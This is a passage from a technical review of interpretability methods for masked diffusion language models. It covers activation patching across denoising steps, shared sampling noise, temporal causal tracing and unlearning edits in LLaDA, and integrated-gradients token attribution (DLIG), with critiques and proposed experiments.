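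Other work on autoregressive models avoids rerunning the generation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied 32 arithmetic word problems in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They took each attention head's output at each token of a written-out solution and inserted it at the answer position of a run without such a solution, using a separate forward pass for each insertion. Patching single heads hardly affected the answer, but patching a set of heads together did. The same design could show whether activations from an earlier denoising step contain information about the answer, but not how they influenced the text, because it bypasses the sampler.

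### Using the same random numbers in both runs

The example has no randomness because the sampler always writes the most probable token. If the sampler drew tokens at random, the patched and unpatched runs could differ by chance. At position 2 in step 1, the unpatched model gives "Ann" a probability of 0.30. Two independent draws from this prediction would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.30 × 0.70), so a patch that did nothing would still often seem to change the word.

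Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, remove this chance variation by separating the noise from the model. They add a random number $g_w$ from a Gumbel distribution to the logit $\ell_w$ of each token $w$ and choose the largest sum:

$$v = \arg\max_w\,(\ell_w + g_w).$$

This gives every token its normal probability, but fixing the $g_w$ determines which token is chosen. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing by recording the noise behind one text and replaying it after changing the prompt.

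If "Ann" and "Bob" share all the probability, the patch at position 2 changes "Bob" to "Ann" in 25% of draws with shared noise and never changes "Ann" to "Bob". With independent noise, the patched and unpatched words would differ in 52% of pairs, and in 13.5% of all pairs "Ann" would change to "Bob". The average effect is 0.25 in both cases, but estimating it takes fewer runs with shared noise.

A researcher should generate separate noise for each step and position in advance and use it in both runs, because sharing only a random seed can mismatch the noise when the unmasking order changes. The first random numbers would go to position 2 in one run and position 1 in the other. Some samplers also choose the position at random, as in *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025), and both runs should then share the noise for that choice too.

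Ravfogel and colleagues caution that Gumbel noise is only one possible mechanism. Others give the same probabilities but pair the outcomes differently. The choice of mechanism doesn't change the average effect of a patch, but it does affect claims about what one particular text would have been.

### Filling several blanks at once

Samplers often fill every blank whose confidence exceeds a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.50 would fill both blanks at step 1 in both runs, leaving no second step for the patch to influence. The patch would change the text from "Ann gave the toy to Bob" to "Bob gave the toy to Ann" and have an effect of 0.25 on the score.

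With a threshold of 0.58, both blanks pass in the unpatched run, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.70, so the sampler fills them in one step. In the patched run, position 1 passes with 0.80, but position 2 fails with 0.55 and the sampler leaves it for step 2, where "Ann" reaches 0.75. The effect is again 0.45, but the patch has also changed the number of steps. Forcing an order in such a case means fixing which blanks the sampler fills together as well as their sequence.

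Filling two blanks together also removes the path between them, because neither prediction depends on the other. If the unpatched sampler drew both words at random in one step, it would write "Ann gave the toy to Ann" with probability 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. If it filled position 1 first, the probability would be 0.60 × 0.10, or 6%. An experiment that fills one blank per step can therefore find an influence between two words that is absent when the same model runs faster by filling both blanks at once.

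If the sampler can remask tokens, as in *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), a patch could also make it erase a word it had already written. The scored position may then be filled more than once, so the researcher has to specify which fill to score.

### Gradients stop at the sampler

EAP-IG and other gradient methods cannot track a patch's effect through the sampler, because a small change in confidence usually doesn't change which blank the sampler fills or which token it puts there. The gradient of this discrete choice is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice switches.

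We can calculate the size of the error if we apply the example patch gradually and assume that every probability at step 1 changes linearly from its unpatched to its patched value. When position 1 is always unmasked first, the score stays at 0.10 until a quarter of the patch has been applied. At that point "Bob" becomes more probable than "Ann" at position 1, and the score jumps to 0.75 and stays there. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients estimate an effect of zero when the true effect is 0.65.

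When the order is free to change, the score rises slowly from 0.30 to 0.42 until about 46% of the patch is in place. Then the order switches and the score jumps to 0.75. Integrated gradients capture only the slow rise of about 0.12 and miss the jump of 0.33. The step-by-step scores of Kong and colleagues avoid this problem but leave out any influence that passes through the tokens.

The zero slope here comes from the sampler, so it affects every metric that depends on later text. Switching to another metric, which is the remedy for zero slope in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), won't help.

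One substitute is the straight-through estimator from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which uses the real discrete choice in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth softmax when computing gradients. The estimate is biased. In the example, it would take the gradient of the step 2 score at the embedding of "Ann" and extrapolate linearly to the embedding of "Bob", a large jump for a nonlinear network. Lowering the softmax's temperature brings it closer to a discrete choice, which reduces the bias but increases the variance, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) used a similar relaxation to send gradients through whole generation runs for DNA and proteins. This requires keeping the gradients of every step, which would take a lot of memory in a model the size of LLaDA.

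Another substitute estimates the slope of an average score $f$ from many random runs $z$:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\,\nabla \log p(z)\big].$$

This estimator, called REINFORCE, needs only the probability of each choice, and *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025) suggests it for scores that have no usable gradient. It is unbiased but noisy. Garg and colleagues used a version of it to learn their masking schedules. The validation loss fell on four of six datasets, but the quality of the generated data improved little, which they suspect was due to high variance in the loss. REINFORCE also requires random sampling, so it cannot measure a patch's effect under a strict confidence rule.

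Zhao and colleagues tuned their rule for choosing blanks by evolutionary search instead of gradients, since the search needs only the final accuracy. That was practical for 393 parameters but would not be for a million edges. A compromise that takes less compute for circuit work is to use gradients within step 1 on quantities that change smoothly, such as the logit difference between "Ann" and "Bob" at position 1 or the gap in confidence between the two blanks, which the patch moves from −0.10 to +0.25. Components with a large estimated influence on either quantity are candidates for real patches, with the later steps run in full.

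## Tracing a fact across a whole denoising run

Single-pass causal tracing shows where LLaDA retrieves a fact while the whole answer is still masked. In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao and colleagues extend the method to a full denoising run by restoring a state at one step and scoring the answer at later steps. They report that facts become recoverable in the lower and middle layers during the second and third steps, and that the early MLP site known from autoregressive models disappears. The timing result is based on eight facts and has other plausible explanations. The trace also can't show that the early site disappears, because it restores one MLP at a time and leaves out the effect within the patched step.

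### Three runs and a delayed score

TimeROME-DLM is a method for making a model forget chosen facts, and tracing is its first stage. It runs the model three times from the same question:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally. The researchers store the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer at the subject's tokens, at every denoising step.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens at every step. The sampler fills the blanks with whatever the model then predicts.
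3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one clean value at the subject's tokens, in one layer $\ell$, one module $m$ and one step $k$. The sampler then continues freely, with the subject still noisy at every later step.

The temporal indirect effect is the gain in the log-probability of the object $o$ at a later step $k'$. The paper defines it as

$$\mathrm{TIE}(k') = \log p_\theta\big(o \mid do(h_{\ell,k,m} = h^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,k,m}),\, x^{\text{corr}}_{k'}\big) - \log p_\theta\big(o \mid x^{\text{corr}}_{k'}\big),$$

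where $x^{\text{corr}}_{k'}$ is the partly filled text of the corrupted run and $do(\cdot)$ marks the restoration. To get one number for each layer, module and step, Yao and colleagues average over all later steps with weights proportional to $e^{-\tau(k'-k)}$. With $\tau = 1$ and eight steps numbered 0 to 7, a patch at step 1 would draw 63% of its score from step 2 and another 23% from step 3.

### Which text does the patched run see?

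Taken literally, this definition always gives zero. Both terms use the corrupted run's text at step $k'$, and without caching, an earlier patch can affect a later step only by changing the text. The two predictions are therefore identical if both runs use the same noise.

The description of the patched run implies a different calculation. Yao and colleagues write that the sampler fills later tokens autonomously, so that the effect of the patch propagates through the rest of the run. The patched run must then have its own text $x^{\text{patch}}_{k'}$, and the effect would be

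$$\log p_\theta(o \mid x^{\text{patch}}_{k'}) - \log p_\theta(o \mid x^{\text{corr}}_{k'}).$$

This is probably what they computed, since the published heatmaps are not zero everywhere. A third possibility is that the patch stays on at step $k'$, but this conflicts with their account of the code, in which the patch applies at exactly one layer and step. The paper's algorithm doesn't settle the question, because it specifies that the corrupted run records the object's log-probability at each step but not what the patched run records. Yao and colleagues promised to release their experimental materials on acceptance, but no public code appears to resolve the question.

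An invented example shows what the corrected formula measures. Suppose the question is where a fictional author was born, the answer is "Lisbon, Portugal", and the scored object is "Portugal". In the corrupted run, the sampler writes "Rome" at step 1, and the model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.02 at step 2. Patching at step 1 makes the sampler write "Lisbon" instead, which raises the probability of "Portugal" at step 2 to 0.90. The effect is ln(0.90/0.02), or 3.8 nats. But the author's name is noisy again at step 2, so the model predicts the country from the city. If the patch had raised the probability of "Lisbon" but not above that of "Rome", both runs would have written "Rome" and the effect would have been zero.

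The score also leaves out step $k$ itself, where the restored state acts directly on the prediction. Single-pass tracing measures this direct effect. In a temporal trace, a component that restores the right answer within one pass gets credit only if that changes what the sampler then writes.

The paper also doesn't specify whether later steps count once the sampler has filled the object's position. The model still outputs probabilities there, but LLaDA's training loss covers only masked positions, so nothing trained those outputs to be meaningful. The choice could affect many of the scores late in a run.

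### Layers 8 to 19, steps 1 and 2

Yao and colleagues traced eight facts from TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, in LLaDA-8B-Base. They presumably used the version they had fine-tuned on the biographies, since the original model couldn't have learned invented facts. The largest effects came from restoring the residual stream in layers 8 to 19 at steps 1 and 2 of 8, counting from 0. Restoring only an attention output or an MLP output had much smaller effects.

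Eight facts is a small sample for a score based on log probability, because one fact with a tiny starting probability could produce most of the average. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million counts as 6.9 nats, although the answer remains very unlikely, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 counts as 0.7. When Yao and colleagues choose where to edit, they also average the size of each effect regardless of its sign, so a patch that raises one answer by 3 nats and lowers another by 3 scores 3 rather than zero. This favours patches that disturb the run strongly, whether or not they restore the fact, and replacing the whole residual stream disturbs it more than replacing one module's output.

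They explain the timing by saying that the model settles factual content when most positions are still masked but the subject's tokens are already determined. But in this experiment the subject is part of the question and is visible from step 0, so it can't explain why steps 1 and 2 matter more than step 0.

Another explanation is that the clean run may already have written "Lisbon" by step 2, and the subject's positions can attend to that word. The stored subject state could then contain part of the answer, copied from the text. Inserting it into the corrupted run would help the model towards "Portugal" even if the subject's own lookup contributed nothing. This copying can't happen at step 0, when the whole answer is masked, so it would make patching look more effective at slightly later steps. It might also make patching look more effective in middle layers, since attention needs at least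 one layer to bring the answer back to the subject. A fairer clean state would come from an extra forward pass on the corrupted run's own text at step $k$, with the noise removed from the subject.

An early peak may not be specific to facts either. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) added noise to the prompt's embeddings during a short window of steps and compared the finished text with an undisturbed version. Across 100 prompts, early noise changed the meaning far more than late noise, which mainly changed the wording. Words written early influence every later step, so restoring almost any important state might work best near the start. Tracing a fact alongside a matched property such as tone would show whether the timing differs for facts.

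Evidence from other properties suggests that timing varies by property and by model. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow topic, sentiment and style through generation. In MDLM, a 124-million-parameter diffusion model, topic features had completed half of their growth after 2% of the steps, compared with 23% for sentiment. Topic emerged gradually in LLaDA, whereas all three properties emerged in the last quarter of the run in Dream. A peak at steps 1 and 2 in LLaDA is therefore weak evidence of when the same facts would emerge in Dream.

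The timing depends on the prompt even within LLaDA. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) tracked when the correct answer first became LLaDA's top prediction on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This often happened well before decoding ended, whether LLaDA unmasked tokens by confidence or in random order, and adding a suffix to the prompt made it happen much earlier. Yao and colleagues show the trace for only one sampling setup, so it is unclear whether the peak would stay at steps 1 and 2 with a different order or number of steps.

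### Editing one step or all of them

The edit makes little use of the traced step. Yao and colleagues add their correction at every denoising step and always to the residual stream, so the trace determines only the layer, for which they use layer 19. At each token with residual state $h$, the edit computes

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, D^\top (UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} U h.$$

The rows of $U$ are stored subject states, so $Uh$ measures how closely the token matches each subject. These states come from step 0, not from steps 1 and 2. The rows of $D$ are the shifts that would turn each original answer into a target such as "I don't know." The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength, $\lambda$ stabilises the inverse, and a further setting keeps only the largest terms.

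The log-probability of the 40 facts to be forgotten fell by 83 nats with the edit active at every step, and by 32 with the edit limited to step 2. Yao and colleagues use this comparison to justify editing at every step, because the sampler may write the answer at any of them. The comparison suggests that editing throughout the run has a larger effect, but it can't show that step 2 is special, since they report no result for any other single step.

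The paper also describes the 32-nat condition in two ways, as "k=2 alone" and as "early-only". These lead to different conclusions about which steps matter, assuming the run has eight steps whose effects simply add up. If the 32 nats came from step 2 alone, the other seven steps would contribute 51 nats, or about 7 each, and step 2 would be more than four times as effective as their average. If "early-only" means steps 0 to 2, those three would contribute about 11 nats each and the remaining five about 10 each, so early and late steps would be about equally effective.

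A fair test of timing would also allow both edits the same total damage to output quality. In Zhou and colleagues' idealised model of steering, an intervention of strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ shifts the output by $\alpha_t s_t$ and damages quality by $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$, so the best schedule sets $\alpha_t$ in proportion to $s_t/c_t$. If a given strength did the same damage at every step, an edit at one step could be $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times as strong as an edit at eight steps for the same total damage. If forgetting grew in proportion to strength, the 32 nats would become about 91, more than the 83 from editing throughout. This calculation shows only how much the damage allowance matters, because the real edit is far from linear. Doubling its strength from 1 to 2, while letting more stored facts act at once, increased forgetting from 6 nats to 83.

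It is also unclear how the researchers limited the edit to one step when they scored it. Their tables list 16 Monte Carlo samples per score, which suggests that they computed the score from randomly masked texts rather than a denoising run. Such texts have a mask fraction but no step number, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched mask fractions to steps.

The large effect extends beyond the chosen facts. At the setting that produced the 83-nat drop, the log-probability of facts the model was supposed to retain fell by 54 nats, from −34.8 to −89.1. The same edit, built from 40 facts about invented authors, lowered the log-probability of memorised news text by 122 nats. General damage to the model's predictions could also explain this result, which Yao and colleagues present as successful transfer to other forgetting benchmarks. With a gentler edit, the log-probabilities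 of both the retained facts and the facts to be forgotten fell by less than 2 nats.

A comparison with randomly chosen layers could have shown whether the trace found a useful layer, but the paper's text and results table conflict. According to the text, editing a random layer makes the model forget too much. In the table, the score is −35.55 for a random layer and −35.70 for no edit, which is almost no forgetting. The eight traced facts also came from the set to be forgotten, so the researchers chose the layer using some of the same facts they later used to test the edit.

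### Has the subject site disappeared?

Yao and colleagues argue that the early MLP site disappears in diffusion models because the sampler doesn't fill tokens from left to right. However, Park and Jo found that site in LLaDA and Dream, and Guo and colleagues found it again with a different type of corruption. Park and Jo used one forward pass because repeated denoising would mix contributions from different steps, and their experiment differs from the temporal trace in several other ways.

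| | Yao and colleagues | Park and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Facts traced in LLaDA | 8, invented and learned in fine-tuning | More than 500, about the real world |
| Positions patched | The subject only | Every token |
| MLP or attention outputs restored | One layer | Ten neighbouring layers |
| Answer during tracing | Partly filled after step 0, with different words in each run | Fully masked |
| Score | Log-probability at later steps | Share of lost probability recovered in the same pass |

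Yao and colleagues' heatmaps compare patches at different layers and steps, but every patch is at the subject, so the heatmaps can't show that the subject has lost importance relative to other tokens. If anything, the large effects in the residual stream show that the subject's state still matters.

The MLPs may look weak because Yao and colleagues restored them one at a time. In Guo and colleagues' single-pass trace of LLaDA, restoring the early MLPs together recovered most of the answer, but restoring any one of them recovered almost none of it. Restoring a single MLP would therefore have little visible effect even in one forward pass. Sampling would hide the effect further, since a small change in probability rarely changes which word is chosen.

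A strong effect from restoring the residual stream in layers 8 to 19 is consistent with an early lookup. The residual stream accumulates every layer's output, so restoring it at layer 12 also restores everything the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 have written at that position. Guo and colleagues' traces of LLaDA show both the early MLP effect and the later residual stream effect.

Fine-tuning might still have made a difference. Yao and colleagues taught LLaDA the biographies with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Facts learned this way over ten epochs may depend on different layers from facts learned in pretraining. None of the three studies tested both kinds of fact in the same model.

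The editing results conflict as well. Yao and colleagues report that editors built for autoregressive models either ruin a diffusion model or leave it unchanged. In their main table, MEMIT, which edits early MLPs, lowered the log-probability of the facts to be forgotten by only 3.3 nats and hardly affected the retained ones. Park and Jo's version of MEMIT usually worked in LLaDA when the new answer was one token long. But they measured how often the model produced the new answer, while Yao and colleagues measured how improbable the old one became. The length of the new answer may also matter. If Yao and colleagues used "I don't know." as MEMIT's target, the new answer was several tokens long, and Park and Jo's uncorrected edits often failed at that length too. MEMIT's failure would then be weak evidence that early MLPs are the wrong place to edit.

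### An experiment that would decide

The simplest decisive test would be to repeat Park and Jo's trace at step 0 in the fine-tuned LLaDA, using several hundred biography facts and several hundred ordinary ones, restoring MLP outputs over ten layers at every token and scoring the object in the same pass. If restoring the early MLPs at the subject recovered both kinds of fact, the site would have survived fine-tuning, and its absence from the temporal trace would be due to how that trace measures effects. If it recovered only the ordinary facts, fine-tuning would be the likely cause of the absence.

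To study timing separately, the researcher could take the partly filled text from each step of a clean run and trace it in one pass. All three runs would use the same text and differ only in the noise and the patch, so the sampler couldn't alter the words. This would show whether the site changes as the answer fills in. The score should leave out positions where the answer is already visible. The researcher could then let each run continue, first with a fixed unmasking order and then with a free one. If an MLP effect appeared within a pass but vanished at later steps, that would show that the restored information hadn't changed the text enough to matter.

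The middle-layer result needs a control. The researcher could give the model the clean subject at step 0, fix the subject's MLP outputs in layers 1 to 8 to their noisy values, and store the resulting residual state at layer 12. Inserting this state into the corrupted run would test what the middle layers contribute without the early lookup. If the inserted state recovered almost nothing while the ordinary clean state recovered the answer, the middle layers would be carrying a fact that the early MLPs had retrieved. If it worked nearly as well as the clean state, LLaDA would have another way to retrieve the fact, and the case for a separate middle-layer site would be much stronger.

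## Attributing an output to tokens when the order is not fixed

Causal tracing shows which internal states, when restored, recover a fact. Token attribution divides the credit for a model's score among the words in its input, and takes less compute. In a masked diffusion model, a word the sampler fills in at one step becomes an input at the next, and the unmasking order determines which words were visible when the sampler filled each blank. The same finished text can therefore have several attributions, each correct for a different question.

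### What an attribution has to specify

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five choices that determine what an attribution means: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, the generation process, and the features that can receive credit. In one example, a masked diffusion model receives "The capital of France is" and produces an answer containing "Paris". To explain the model's prediction at one intermediate step, a researcher can credit both the prompt and the earlier text. To find which denoising step did most to commit the answer to "Paris", the researcher can credit only the steps. To find which prompt words explain the finished answer, the researcher can credit only prompt words, such as "France" and "capital".

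The researcher may also want to explain why the sampler filled a particular position first. If the sampler picks positions by confidence, a suitable score is the gap in confidence between that position and the next most confident one. A prompt word could contribute a lot to when "Paris" appeared but little to the choice of "Paris" over "Rome".

For a whole answer, the score has to follow the recorded run. If the sampler fills positions $S_k$ with tokens $v_{k,i}$ at step $k$, and $x_k$ is the text before they are filled, a natural score is

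$$F = \sum_k \sum_{i \in S_k} \log p_\theta(v_{k,i} \mid x_k).$$

Each term scores one token when the sampler fills it. A different order would put different texts $x_k$ on the right-hand side, so the total and how it is divided among the prompt words would usually change, even if the answer stayed the same.

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter in OLMoE-1B-7B, an autoregressive model, on 120 factual questions. When every visible token was eligible, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. The earlier output may itself depend on the prompt, so Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such a result that the prompt mattered little. Excluding the earlier output also reordered the prompt tokens, replacing about half of the top five. Even switching the score from a token's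 logit to its log-probability changed the ranking substantially, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the two.

### Integrated gradients

The main method for dividing the credit is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. (EAP-IG adapts it to score connections between components instead of tokens.) It compares the real input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. The attribution to input number $i$ is

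$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

the change in that input multiplied by the average slope of the score along a straight line from baseline to input. In a language model each $x_i$ is one number in a token's embedding, and a token's credit is the sum over its numbers.

The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness:

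$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" is −0.2 with the real prompt and −5.2 with the baseline. The total credit is the difference, 5.0, of which "France" might receive 3.1, "capital" 1.6 and the other words 0.3.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley-Shubik method, which raises one input at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. Proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties,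 but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

### Does a mask mean "no information"?

Choosing a baseline is difficult in autoregressive models because they have no token for a missing word. Researchers have used vectors of zeros or the padding token, but the model hasn't learned to treat either as a missing word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that masked diffusion removes this problem, because training on masked text makes the mask embedding a learned representation of "no information at this position". They use this embedding as the baseline for Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model that generates text in blocks.

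Older work on models like BERT supports using the mask token as the baseline. Enguehard (2023) found in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that ordinary integrated gradients improved greatly when the mask token replaced the padding token as the baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a model's output was 0.08 for an input of 50 mask tokens and 0.69 for 50 padding tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, because the attributions then describe the output itself and not only its difference from the baseline score.

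Madsen and colleagues go further and describe the line from mask to token as "a path of states the model was trained on", but only its two ends fit that description. In training, every position holds either the mask or a real token, whereas halfway along the line the embedding is half mask and half "France". With 50 evaluation points ending at the real token, 49 of the slopes are computed at such blends. Integrating over blends therefore fails their own definition of a valid attribution, which requires that the model has trained on the altered inputs. Masking "France" and rerunning the model meets that standard.

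It is less clear how much the blends distort the scores. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. With padding as the baseline, this gave better attributions in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with masks as the baseline, the straight line did better on two of the three measures in all nine combinations. A good baseline may therefore matter more than avoiding blends, at least in the sentiment classifiers that both studies tested. Neither study included a diffusion language model.

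The number of masks also affects the output. Piskorz and colleagues found that extra masks lowered LLaDA's accuracy, and diffusion models track the mask fraction internally. If a prompt has 20 tokens and the answer has 10 blanks, masking the whole prompt raises the mask fraction from 33% to 100%, so part of the difference $F(x) - F(x')$ comes from the number of masks. Even an irrelevant word can receive credit, because every visible prompt token lowers that number. Comparing the original prompt with one made of unrelated words, with the same number of tokens, would show how large this part is.

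Enguehard's sequential method would reduce the problem. It moves one word at a time from mask to token and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so the baseline never has more than one extra mask. But its computation grows with the number of words, and the attributions no longer add up to the effect of masking the whole prompt. Masking each word in turn takes less computation and uses only inputs like those seen in training, but it misses redundancy. If a prompt contains both "France" and "French", masking either one may barely affect "Paris", although masking both would.

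### Attribution at any layer and step

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, extended integrated gradients to a grid of layers and denoising steps. Their method is called Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients, or DLIG. At step $t$, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the partly filled answer $X_t$, and store the activations $a$ of layer $\ell$.
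2. Replace every prompt token with a mask, keep $X_t$ unchanged, and store the new activations $a'$ of the same layer.
3. Move the layer's activations from $a'$ to $a$ in small increments. At each point, run only the layers above $\ell$ and compute the slope of the score $F_t$.
4. Multiply the average slope by $a - a'$, and add up the results at each position.

In symbols, let $g_{ij}(u)$ be the slope of $F_t$ with respect to number $j$ of the activation at position $i$, when layer $\ell$ is set to $u$. With $m$ points $u_1, \dots, u_m$ spaced evenly from $a'$ to $a$ and ending at $a$, position $i$ receives the credit

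$$s_i = \sum_j \bar g_{ij}\,(a_{ij} - a'_{ij}), \qquad \bar g_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}(u_1) + \dots + g_{ij}(u_m)}{m}.$$

The state at a prompt position supports the target if the position's total is positive and works against the target if it is negative.

Above the embeddings, attribution scores apply to positions and not strictly to words. By layer 10, the state at "France" may include information that attention has moved from "capital", much as the subject's state in LLaDA includes information from relation words. The answer positions can also receive credit, because their activations change when masks replace the prompt. The scores at the prompt positions therefore may not add up to the prompt's whole effect.

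#### Self-generated and fixed completions

The score $F_t$ is based on the log-probabilities of target tokens. By default, the targets are the tokens already present in $X_t$ (self-generated targets). The alternative is a fixed completion, such as a reference answer, which stays the same at every step.

Self-generated targets follow what the model wrote, but as the formula shows, each scored token is already in the input, at a position where training doesn't make the model's output meaningful. (In Aswal and Hudelot's model, the top prediction matched the visible token 78.9% of the time.) The score is also computed on the text after the token was chosen. To explain why the sampler wrote "Paris", a researcher would have to score "Paris" on the text from just before, when that position was still masked.

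Keeping $X_t$ unchanged also leaves out any influence that reaches a token through tokens written at earlier steps. If "Paris" is already visible when the sampler writes "Seine", masking the prompt may hardly affect "Seine", even though the prompt led the sampler to write "Paris".

#### Which guarantees carry over

For one layer and one step, DLIG is ordinary integrated gradients applied to the function computed by the layers above. Aswal and Hudelot show that four properties follow:

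- **Completeness:** the credit over all positions adds up to the change in $F_t$ from inserting the prompt.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function from layer $\ell$ upwards get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** the difference between the attributions for two fixed targets is a valid attribution of the difference between their scores.
- **Symmetry:** interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines receive equal credit.

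Linearity is the most useful property in practice, because contrasting "Paris" with "Rome" removes whatever supports both equally. Implementation invariance is weaker than in the original method, because two models could give identical answers to every prompt and still differ at layer 10, where their attributions could differ too.

None of the properties connects one step to another. Each step has its own text and its own score, so adding the credit at steps 5 and 6 doesn't decompose any single output.

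### Word senses, graph reasoning and infilling

Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a 24-layer model converted from GPT-2. They used 64 denoising steps and filled positions in random order. The results therefore don't cover samplers whose order depends on the model's confidence.

#### Word senses

In the first task, the model had to decide whether a word such as "channel" has the same meaning in two sentences. It strongly favoured "Yes", answering 90.8% of the same-sense pairs correctly but only 36.4% of the others. One possible reason was that the model uses the prompt in different layers for "Yes" and "No". To check, the researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the credit assigned to the prompt there. The averages were almost identical, at 7.017 for "Yes" and 7.014 for "No".

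The "Yes" and "No" answers did differ in timing. Aswal and Hudelot recorded the first step from which the final answer's probability stayed above 0.5. In a random pair of one "Yes" and one "No" response, the "Yes" reached this point earlier about two-thirds of the time (counting ties as half). This measure comes directly from the model's probabilities, so it doesn't need attribution.

They conclude that DLIG provides evidence against the depth explanation with little compute. But the self-generated score can't be computed until the sampler has written some output. At the first step, 93.0% of the examples had no credit to measure, whereas the model was typically confident in "Yes" responses from that step onwards. The average depth therefore describes how the prompt supports an answer that has already been written, and the model could still have used different layers to decide on that answer.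 Different distributions of credit across the layers can also have the same average depth.

#### Graph reasoning

The second task, ProsQA, gives a list of invented facts and a question with two options. For example, if Bob is a yerpus and every yerpus is a shumpus, the answer to "Is Bob a shumpus or a lempus?" follows in two steps. Other facts in the list are distractors. The analysis covered 286 correct answers and 69 wrong ones, and excluded 145 that named the wrong subject or a concept that was not one of the two options.

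Aswal and Hudelot used linearity to attribute the contrast between the correct sentence and the same sentence with the wrong option. They then measured the share of positive credit that fell on the chain of facts leading to the correct answer. In successful cases, this share exceeded the chain's share of the fact tokens by 0.150, so a chain with 30% of the tokens would receive 45% of the credit. For random sets of facts of the same size, the difference averaged −0.020, with a 95th percentile of 0.075. Credit was most concentrated in the middle and upper layers at early steps, and it rose from the first fact in the chain to the last.

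The failures had nearly the same excess, 0.138. Aswal and Hudelot infer that the model finds the right facts even when it answers wrongly, so its errors come from how it uses them.

Simple copying could produce much of this pattern. The last fact in the correct chain names the correct option, and the contrast measures support for that name. If the model raised the probability of "shumpus" because the word appears in a fact, that fact would receive credit even if the model didn't follow the chain. The rise towards the last fact fits this explanation. The comparison with random sets doesn't rule it out, because those sets match the chain in size but not in whether they name the answer. Repeating the analysis without the tokens that name either option would show whether the earlier facts receive more than their share of the credit. The objection would apply especially to the result for failures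 if the researchers used their published formula unchanged, because it measures support for the correct option, which the model didn't choose.

#### Infilling

For the third task, the model wrote the missing third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. Credit was highest just outside the gap on both sides, and averaged 34.2 on the left and 32.5 on the right. So the model used the later sentences, which an autoregressive model writing the story in order could not use.

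Aswal and Hudelot also compared the total credit to the context with output quality, measured by word overlap with the original sentence. The correlation across all steps was only 0.013. It was absent at the first steps and grew later, which they present as evidence that reliance on context starts to predict quality once the sentence takes shape. Another of their analyses weakens this interpretation, because total credit did not distinguish the better half of the stories from the worse half at any step, with scores between 0.485 and 0.533, where 0.5 is chance.

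When the original sentence was used as a fixed target, the overall correlation rose to 0.197 and was roughly constant from the first step. Aswal and Hudelot suspect that this happens because good completions resemble the original sentence, which gives that target a stronger signal regardless of how the model uses context. The average ratio of right-hand to left-hand credit also rose, from 0.98 to 1.12, so which side appears to matter more depends on the target.

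They also report that reliance on context strengthens late in generation. The average credit rose from 59.4 at step 39, the first step at which every story had a scorable token, to 63.9 at step 63. The average at step 1 was 102.0, but it included only 124 stories. The fall from 102.0 could mean that the prompt adds less once part of the sentence is visible, or that those 124 stories were unusual. Following them through the whole run would distinguish between these explanations.

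### What the researchers checked by intervention

DLIG includes one real intervention, masking the whole prompt, and the resulting change in score is the total credit it divides among tokens. Aswal and Hudelot did not test this division. They didn't mask the highest-scoring words or patch any activations, and they describe the method's results as hypotheses for such experiments to confirm.

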